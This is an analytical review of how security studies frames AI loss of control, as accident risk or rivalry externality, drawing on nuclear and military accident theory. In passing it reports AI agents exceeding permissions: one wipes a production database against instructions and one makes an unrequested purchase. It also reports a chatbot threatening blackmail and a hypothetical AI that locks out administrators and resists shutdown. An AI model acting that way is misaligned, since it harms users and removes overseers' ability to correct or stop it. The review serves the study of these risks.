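# AI loss of control as accident risk or race externality in security studies

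## Loss of control and the state-centred view of AI

Security studies is the part of international relations that deals with war, deterrence and the safety of states. Its scholars have mostly treated artificial intelligence the way they treated aircraft and missiles, as something that governments build, buy and use against each other. AI safety researchers worry instead that people will lose control of the AI systems themselves. Such a loss of control could be seen as an accident, like a reactor meltdown, or as a result of rivalry, with competitors hurrying and skimping on safety. It may also fit neither category.

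People who see AI loss of control as an accident risk turn to safety engineers, while those who see it as a product of rivalry turn to diplomats. If both groups have misjudged the danger, it could remain even if the engineers and diplomats did their jobs well. Security scholars have also come late to the question of how to classify this danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that international relations scholars have looked overwhelmingly at narrow AI, which works only in particular domains. They add loss of control to two dangers familiar from older arms races, falling behind a rival and setting off a war.

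### Losing control and having the wrong aims

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Some definitions are narrower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, counts only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

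Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual definitions of loss of control. Their literature survey in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* found that most writers mean control over the AI and seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. They also insist that control always belongs to someone and always exists at some level. This matters especially when states are involved, because a defence ministry might be unable to stop a system that its supplier can still switch off. Whether control has been lost then depends on whose control is meant.

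An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. This can happen without any malfunction. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin.

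A misaligned system can still be under control. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended that, so the chatbot counts as misaligned, but the company running it could still change it or turn it off. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control, but that researchers dispute whether any such measures would stay sufficient as systems become more capable.

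People can also lose control of AI without misalignment. Someone might instruct an AI system to evade oversight, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free, and the system would be doing what that person wanted. People might also hand over one decision after another, under competitive pressure or because the system had earned their trust, until the decisions became too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. Writers on the subject call this gradual handover passive loss of control.

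Or the system might simply fail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, call this "pure malfunction". Their example is a quirk in two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a very rare string of characters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". The error was harmless, but nobody knew about the underlying fault until users stumbled on it, and a system with far more power could have a similar fault.

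Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system will stay controllable, while Stix and colleagues think that pure malfunctions would remain a threat even if someone solved alignment completely. Much of this disagreement is over the meaning of "alignment". Uuk's group calls a system aligned only if it "robustly" pursues what its developers intend, and a system that breaks down at the wrong moment is hardly robust. Researchers who include reliability in alignment will tend to see loss of control as a single problem, while those who treat reliability separately will see at least two, with malfunctions looking a lot like an ordinary engineering problem.

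### Apollo's three degrees

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a nuisance to the end of humanity, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by it. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage. They ranked these by severity (how many people the event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun), and used the results to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

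Deviation is the mildest of the three categories. The system departs from what people wanted and does some damage, but they can stop it easily and at little expense. One coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web, bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great harm, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the system offline despite its resistance. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main case. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios were bounded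 and four were strict.

None was a deviation, so the Apollo group infers that deviation falls short of loss of control proper. They draw the line at a cost of about $1.4 billion, a threshold taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. They use it to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, that wording covers the wiped database, but the group argues that the Code's drafters can't have meant anything so small, since the Code lists loss of control among systemic risks.

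The three degrees are useful, but the line between the lower two is somewhat questionable because it is based on dollar cost, which measures damage. Loss of control is defined by whether anyone could oversee, correct or stop the system, so an AI system that escaped its operators without causing costly damage would still qualify. The group also used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so its chart in effect has a single dimension and can't show a disaster that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but unstoppable. The group acknowledges that severity and persistence can differ and lists such cases as a subject for further research.

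Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of relevant abilities and tendencies, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and called loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the graver degrees of loss of control. The evidence came from systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

Stix and colleagues observe that events in a single country could set off the strict degree of loss of control, and that every country would suffer it. Each state therefore has a selfish reason to care how carefully the others handle their AI systems. This should interest security scholars however likely or unlikely such an outcome is.

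### AI as an instrument of states

In the state-centred tool view, states are the actors that matter and AI is an instrument they build and use. Few scholars present this view as a doctrine, but it shows in the questions they ask. A good example is the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). RAND, an American policy research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned its papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do valuable work across many fields at least as well as a person can.

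Jim Mitre, Michael Horowitz and the other editors explain in a footnote to their introduction that "stability" and "instability" generally refer to conflict between states, though they allow that AGI may have other profound effects. A later section of the introduction is called "The Problem of Control: Deterrence and Governance in the AGI Era". A reader from AI safety would expect it to be about machines, because Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI has "the problem of control" in its subtitle. Chin and colleagues summarise Russell's problem as how to ensure that highly capable systems act on human intentions.

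The RAND editors use the phrase differently. Their section covers ways to deter attacks, manage applications of the technology and give states incentives for restraint. It relies on Karl Mueller's account of three ways a state can control foreign governments that might attack its AGI projects. The state can protect the projects so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation, or offer rewards that make peace more attractive.

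Sarah Kreps defines the tool view most clearly, writing that AGI is "not an artificial person but a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning". Governments would use it to trace the economic effects of sanctions or the domestic consequences of a blockade, and to judge how a rival might read a move. Kreps therefore argues for a faster and more open approach to AGI, which would shorten the period before it arrives. In Kreps's view, that period is the dangerous one, because states can't tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. This feeds the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe.

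Kreps accepts that AI can fail. The paper discusses hallucinations, which are confident errors that language models produce, and the risk that leaders who trust them will escalate a crisis by mistake. It proposes testing systems early and writing protocols for known failures, much as air forces keep maintenance records. The tool view therefore allows for faulty equipment but leaves out systems with goals of their own. Yet Kreps's fuller definition of AGI includes "autonomous reasoning, learning, and planning", so the tool view depends heavily on whether a system can plan autonomously and still be only a tool. Even the coin-seeking agent, a very simple system, went somewhere its developers had not intended.

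AI companies sometimes take a similar view. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) judge AI by its effects on the functions of statecraft. They examine three paths, which are deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's understanding of its competitors. Their opening example supposes that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, which would threaten missile submarines that navies expected to keep hidden for decades. They mention the possibility that a state loses control of its AI when surveying other people's work, but not when discussing the three paths. They do note that AI companies already devote much of their attention to alignment, which suggests a division of labour in which engineers work on alignment and strategists study how states will use AI.

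James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the RAND collection, openly makes the same division. Fearon takes up a list of five hard national security problems by Mitre and a co-author, the fourth of which is the emergence of artificial entities "with their own agency to threaten global security". Fearon argues at length about wonder weapons and the balance of power, but says of the fourth problem only, "I do not have considered views on (4)". Fearon's reason is that useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if writers may credit AGI with any power that the laws of physics permit, because there is no end to the threats one can imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They are right, but their point doesn't help a strategist decide what to do.

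Security scholars can also treat loss of control as a security problem, one that rivalry brings about. Miles Brundage's paper in the same collection lists loss of human control over an advanced system as one of four kinds of crisis, alongside a war that automated systems escalate within moments, a preemptive war, and a catastrophic AI-assisted attack. Brundage argues that fierce competition makes all four more likely.

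### Accident, misuse and structure

The categories security writers use for loss of control owe much to a short essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts were dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accident risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, such as to make deepfakes. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, to the engineer who could have been more careful or the criminal someone could have stopped.

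They proposed a third category, structure, for risks that arise from the incentives and setting in which people act. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped bring on a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. A risk is structural if it would have stayed about the same had one person behaved better. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

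AI and its structural setting affect each other. AI can change the setting, for example by making nuclear forces easier to find, which could tempt a frightened government to strike early. The setting can also change how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, an accident whose earlier causes were structural. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

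Loss of control can therefore be classed as an accident, because the system did something nobody intended, or as a structural risk, because rivalry led people to deploy a system they could not control. Bengio and colleagues take roughly the first view. They divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and list loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) takes the structural view. It hypothesises that conflict involving lesser powers makes the deployment of misaligned systems more likely, but acknowledges that the evidence for this link is thinner than for other dangers it studies. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, goes further and treats accidents and misuse in general as products of a larger social and technical system.

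Classing loss of control as an accident risk is compatible with classing it as a race externality, as the Uber crash shows. Bengio's group itself warns that competition may lead companies to cut back on safeguards. (The unusual case in which a person orders an AI system to escape belongs under misuse.) But a writer can use either heading without asking what the system was trying to do. Some classifications do take this into account. Chin and colleagues mention a common scheme that replaces accident with misalignment, so its headings are misuse, misalignment and structure.

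### Three tests of absorption

It is easy to place a danger under one of a framework's headings, but doing so shows little about whether the framework can absorb the concern. To absorb it, the framework must pass three tests. It passes the description test if its account of what happened includes the part that worried people, the cause test if the causes it identifies would have changed the outcome had they been different, and the remedy test if the measures it recommends would reduce the danger.

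A framework can be good for describing a problem but bad for choosing a remedy. Zebra mussels, for example, are small shellfish that reached the Great Lakes of North America in the 1980s, in ballast water that ships took on abroad and emptied on arrival. They went on to clog the intake pipes of waterworks and power stations. An official who handles pollution from ships can accurately describe this as a vessel discharging something harmful into a lake, and can name the discharge as the cause. The standard remedy is to stop the discharge and clean up what is left. That works for oil, but mussels reproduce. Once they had settled in, even the strictest ballast rules could keep out the next species and do almost nothing about this one, though the same rules might have been enough a few years earlier.

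The two accounts of loss of control face different difficulties on these tests. The accident account can draw on a large body of theory, including the idea of a normal accident, which a complex and tightly coupled system will eventually produce however well people run it. But this account may have difficulty with description if the system at fault was working well towards the wrong goal. The rivalry account readily explains why careful people would do something careless, but has more difficulty with the remedy. Competitors who made peace and took all the time they wanted might still not know how to give an AI system the aims they intended. In that case, rivalry would explain their earlier haste, but ending it would not remove the rest of the danger.

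## How safety theories explain accidents in nuclear and military systems

The theory of normal accidents grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the reactor's core melted, and the plant came close to releasing a disastrous amount of radioactivity. The company that ran it does not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow sums up the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. He is more alarmed by the possibility that even a company that did its best would eventually have had an accident.

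### Why some accidents are normal

Perrow starts from the premise that in any system, equipment will break, procedures will leave things out and operators will make mistakes. Engineers add alarms, buffers and backups, which usually deal with any single failure. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures happen together and interact in a way that designers did not foresee and operators were not trained to handle.

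How likely this is depends on what Perrow calls interactive complexity. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle has obvious effects further along. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm an earlier one, so a fault can show up somewhere unexpected. Complex systems have many of these loops and shared connections, and their operators often have only indirect readings of what is happening inside.

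How far a failure spreads depends on coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and no good way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill someone else can teach the class. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can hold back the water once the wall fails, but it is also linear, so the cause is usually easy to understand. Perrow worries about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which he says include nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and military early warning.

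These systems are also hard to command, because an organisation can hardly be centralised and decentralised at once. Tight coupling requires central authority, since events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local authority, since only operators close to the trouble can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow found that managers of risky systems usually centralised control too much. He saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the systems less efficient.

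Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone, but together the failures produced readings that were accurate but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. The designers had never imagined that pockets of steam could make the readings misleading in this way. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong, which probably saved the rest of the core.

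Perrow calls an accident normal when the system's design makes it inevitable sooner or later, even if it is very rare. Most accidents are not normal in this sense. Perrow excludes the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. In the purest normal accident, nobody is under pressure to produce and nobody has done anything seriously wrong. In Perrow's theory, competition makes normal accidents more frequent but is not their root cause. Firms that run their plants hotter and faster to compete have more small failures, and so more chances for those failures to combine.

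The theory also helps explain why dangerous systems can have good safety records, since an accident becomes a catastrophe only when other conditions are present. The chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands because the gas was toxic and the wind carried it to a large population nearby that had no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad if the other conditions had been present. Perrow concludes that society should abandon some systems, shrink others, and redesign the rest to be simpler and less tightly coupled.

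### The high-reliability reply

A group of researchers based at Berkeley thought this too pessimistic. They had noticed that a few organisations ran hazardous technology for years with hardly any accidents, and they wanted to know how. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits Todd La Porte and colleagues with starting this research. Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were among those who developed it.

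Aircraft carriers became their best-known example. The navy has a strict chain of command, yet La Porte and Paula Consolini reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could abort a landing. At least three people shared control of the setting of the arresting gear, which stops an aircraft as it lands, and a senior officer supervised them. This suggests an answer to Perrow's problem of command. Authority can stay with senior staff in quiet times and pass to front-line staff in a crisis, provided that everyone has trained hard and shares the same priorities.

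Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the approach to five maxims, which the essay *High reliability organizations* lists. Members of a reliable organisation watch for weak signals of trouble, distrust simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to whoever knows most. The essay notes that the maxims omit some points other researchers had stressed, including a firm commitment to safety among top managers, who must also consider costs and profits.

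The evidence from aircraft carriers is weaker than it looks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the researchers picked organisations because they were safe, so they could not tell whether the habits they saw caused that safety. The researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. The technology had changed slowly for decades, so crews had plenty of time to learn it.

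Even the sailor has authority only to send an aircraft away, not to order it to land. Sending it away is almost always safe in the empty skies around a carrier, but it may not be near a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local authority seems to work best when there is a safe state that anyone can choose without knowing much about the rest of the system.

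### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The two schools could each keep citing favourable examples, crashes for one and safe flights for the other, without settling their dispute. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both against the history of American nuclear weapons, using formerly classified archives. According to teaching slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, he checked whether the conditions each school emphasises were present in particular incidents and whether they had affected safety. His choice of case favoured the optimists, because nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon or started a nuclear war by accident, and few organisations had better reasons to be careful.

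Sagan's cases include a 1968 bomber crash at Thule, Greenland, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 are easier to study in detail because the US government has released many of the documents.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

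Technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into a computer by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

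In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded through the White House a reassuring account that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had written for President Carter. Brown reported that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but that within a minute officers had noticed that their satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Brown wrote that "the systems worked as designed" and that new rules for connecting the test computer had removed any chance of a repeat. A later posting by the National Security Archive seems to conflict with this account, reporting that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens.

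Seven months later, the warning system produced another false alarm, for a different reason. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. The bomber crews still started their engines, because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack.

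The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon received a different picture. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this type of conference set off precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

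The fault lay in a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that programmers had installed a change to catch this error, but that it did not identify the error immediately.

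In a well-known story about one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a telephone call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and was about to ring the president when he learned from another call that it was a false alarm. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. hour much better.

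Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people had caught the machines' errors. Their view has considerable merit, since officers could compare NORAD's figures with data directly from some of the sensors, and did so within minutes. Sagan treats the same events as normal accidents. Officers might have been more nervous if an alarm had come during a crisis or coincided with a Soviet missile test, and they might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

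Near-misses alone can't settle this. Leveson and colleagues remark that Sagan's collection could show either how lucky the United States was or how well it had protected itself. Sagan's argument about learning, which high-reliability organisations are supposed to be good at, is stronger. NORAD did learn something from the 1979 false alarm, since no fighters took off when alarms came again the following June. But officials mostly blamed a tape or a chip, whereas Sagan thinks the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. Brown's promise that the test computer would cause no more trouble was probably sound, but it did not protect against the next fault.

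Perrow credits Sagan with adding two reasons to the theory for why organisations learn badly even when much is at stake. Large organisations have limited powers of attention and calculation, so they fall back on routines. They also contain groups with their own interests, which led to poor training and the wrong lessons in the nuclear forces. UNESP's slides add that safety is difficult to measure and that discipline has drawbacks. Strict discipline makes crews careful, but it can also make them loyal enough to keep embarrassing mistakes quiet. In later work, Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices can themselves cause accidents.

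In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan uses accident theory to criticise how security scholars think about states. Waltz expects governments to handle nuclear weapons carefully because doing so is obviously in their interest. Sagan replies that organisations are "not simply tools in the hands of higher-level authorities". Weapon operators, their commanders and the rival services all want somewhat different things, so the state's actions may serve none of its interests very well. Since the 1990s, security studies has therefore had a theory of accidents that does not treat the state as a single careful user of its weapons.

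### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects both schools. She and her colleagues object that Perrow's classification doesn't match the accident record, since aircraft are in the most dangerous group but rarely crash, while mining is in a safer group and kills many people. The objection is a little unfair, because Perrow says that mines mostly have ordinary, preventable accidents, which his classification wasn't meant to predict.

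Their other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Perrow treats whole industries as complex or tightly coupled, although engineers can often choose how complex or tightly coupled to make a system. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

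Leveson mainly objects that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though every part worked as specified. The landing legs sent out spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. Extra legs or a second copy of the software would not have prevented the loss.

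Leveson (2019) gives a military example in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles when one pilot carried out a planned test that involved aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the aircraft's software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. Nobody involved seems to have known that the software could do this.

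Leveson's alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. It begins with constraints, such as a rule that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government department, acts on a process to keep it within the constraints and receives feedback about the results. To choose the right action, the controller needs a model of the process and its current state. Many accidents happen because the model no longer matches the process, as when the lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still in the air.

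Controllers are also controlled by those above them. Legislators set rules for regulators, who set standards for companies, whose managers direct the operators. Each level must send instructions down and get honest reports back. An investigator using the model asks which constraint was violated, which controller should have enforced it and what that controller wrongly believed. The causes may date back years, because people gradually relax their controls until a small disturbance is enough to cause an accident.

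Analysts have also used the method before anything went wrong. Operators of the American missile defence system regularly ran tests with simulated interceptors. A study of the system found that for a brief moment after someone connected a live launcher, a command intended for the test could reach it, even with every part working correctly. Something similar happened at NORAD in 1979, when a simulated attack reached a live display. In a study of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, Leveson and colleagues found that hurrying the work would make the design much less safe and would shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers would have to redo so much of the work.

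### Ding's search for earlier causes

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that both older schools explain military accidents mainly by what units do with a system once they have it, and so overlook the contractors who wrote its software years earlier. The American armed forces have usually bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it only near the end, when it is too late and too expensive to change the basic design. The result may be a confusing display, a fault that nobody finds because the developers don't know how soldiers will use the system, or a fault that people find but leave in place.

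Ding studied three accidents that other writers often blame on complexity or poor training, which gave the rival theories a fair chance. He traced each one through declassified documents, old online discussions of computer risks, and interviews with officials and contractors. The strongest evidence for his theory would be a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have overcome. He also looked for signs that the way the forces bought their software had led to the complexity or poor training.

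In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Aegis did not have one, so sailors had to compare altitude readings from different moments and calculate the change themselves during combat. The 153-page official report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

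During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Exercises had already shown that the Patriot was poor at telling friends from enemies. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls let crew at different stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about who controlled which propeller. When the navy asked its crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

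Ding's fourth case is a success. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had built a flight-planning program in short cycles with constant user feedback. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the program began to fail because of the number of flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours.

The accidents make a good case that early decisions matter, but a weaker one that procurement explains more than the older theories, since Ding finds some evidence for all three explanations in each accident. Kabul was a single 17-day operation, and a software failure there would have been less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch. Ding's sample also contains no successful waterfall project. Leveson describes one, the space shuttle's flight software, which NASA's engineers specified in detail before writing any code and which had remarkably few errors. Leveson calls it "patently false"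 that people must build a safety-critical system before they can know what it should do.

Ding accepts that constant revision may not suit nuclear command and control. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can consult users early and then write careful requirements. NASA kept close control of the shuttle's software throughout, while the contractors in the accidents Ding studies worked for years with little advice from the people who would use their systems.

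### The clock at Dhahran

Another Patriot failure occurred during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, explains why.

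When its radar detects a possible Scud, the Patriot uses the missile's speed and the time to calculate where it should appear next, and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from startup and had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 bits of it. This made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was about a third of a second.

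| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100, so its gate was about five times as far off as that. (GAO's distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

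The army already knew about the problem because its Patriot office had received Israeli data on 11 February showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Programmers wrote a correction, and the office released it on 16 February. Five days later the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

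Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, because people understood the cause and had a fix. That seems right, since a single error grew at a steady and predictable rate. Ding also argues that a better culture in the army could not have prevented it, which is harder to accept. American commanders had data recorders but chose not to use them because they feared shutting the system down, while the Israelis used theirs and found the fault. Officials who took weak signals seriously could easily have worked out the 20-hour limit, since a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours means a shift of 50 per cent after 20.

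Leveson's model fits the case most closely, because both the computer's estimate of the Scud's position and the Patriot office's understanding of how soldiers were using the computer were wrong. The designers had expected the Patriot to move often, run for a few hours at a time and shoot at much slower targets in Europe, and too little information came back from Saudi Arabia to correct these assumptions. The close fit doesn't prove much, though, because Leveson says that STAMP leaves out no causes of accidents, which makes it useful to investigators but difficult to refute.

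### Machines without aims

All these writers assume that the dangerous machine has no aims of its own. The reactor at Three Mile Island confused its operators, but their confusion served no goal of the reactor's. Restarting the Patriot would have easily fixed its fault, partly because the Patriot would not have resisted. The writers do attribute aims to the people around the machines. Perrow describes firms that want more output, Sagan describes armed services that protect themselves, and Ding describes contractors that defend profitable ways of working.

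Leveson comes closest to dropping the assumption, because STAMP treats sabotage in the same way as accidents. The analysis is the same whether a fault or an enemy gives a controller a false picture of the world. Leveson's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made the controllers of Iran's nuclear centrifuges register them as spinning too slowly. The controllers kept speeding them up, and the centrifuges wore out. But the hostile aim belonged to the worm's makers, and the centrifuges and their controllers had no stake in the outcome.

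## The case for treating loss of control as an accident

Theories of accidents are largely about the people who build and run machines, so some writers think these theories apply to AI even if an AI system has aims of its own. They argue that, misuse aside, nobody in charge of an AI system wants to lose control of it, and that people lose control because the systems are complex, opaque and fast and the organisations that run them make mistakes. They also argue that whatever reduces accident risk elsewhere, such as incident reporting or careful design, would reduce it here too. They conclude that loss of control is an accident risk and that governments should treat it as one.

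No single author makes the argument in exactly this form. The third premise matters most to a government because it is about what to do. It doesn't follow from the other two, since an accident can have familiar causes and still need a new kind of remedy.

### From military technology to AI

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, used "loss of control" in a broader sense than AI safety researchers usually do. His *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, covers synthetic biology as well as AI and autonomous systems. Danzig expected complex and opaque new technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise from interactions that nobody planned. He also expected the American national security establishment to lose control of its own creations on a number of occasions.

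Danzig was addressing people who thought technological superiority would keep the United States safe. Superiority may well deter an attack, but it cannot deter an accident, since nobody decides to have one. Superiority might even make accidents more likely, because rivals copy new technology quickly, often with less money and attention for safety, and each new system can interact badly with the others. Danzig saw no reliable way to estimate these risks or to stop them growing, and he expected little help from keeping a human "in the loop".

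He recommended that the armed forces shift some of their effort from preparing for hostile acts to preparing for mistakes. He also advised them to design systems that fail less harmfully and to help their opponents control their own technology, since a pathogen or computer virus that escapes in one country can easily reach another.

Danzig's view is still state-centred, but a strategist who accepts it must give up on using deterrence, the field's best-known remedy, against this danger. Sabotage fits the first premise awkwardly, since the saboteur wants the damage. Danzig seems to group it with accidents because in both cases the system's owner has to recover from damage they did not want.

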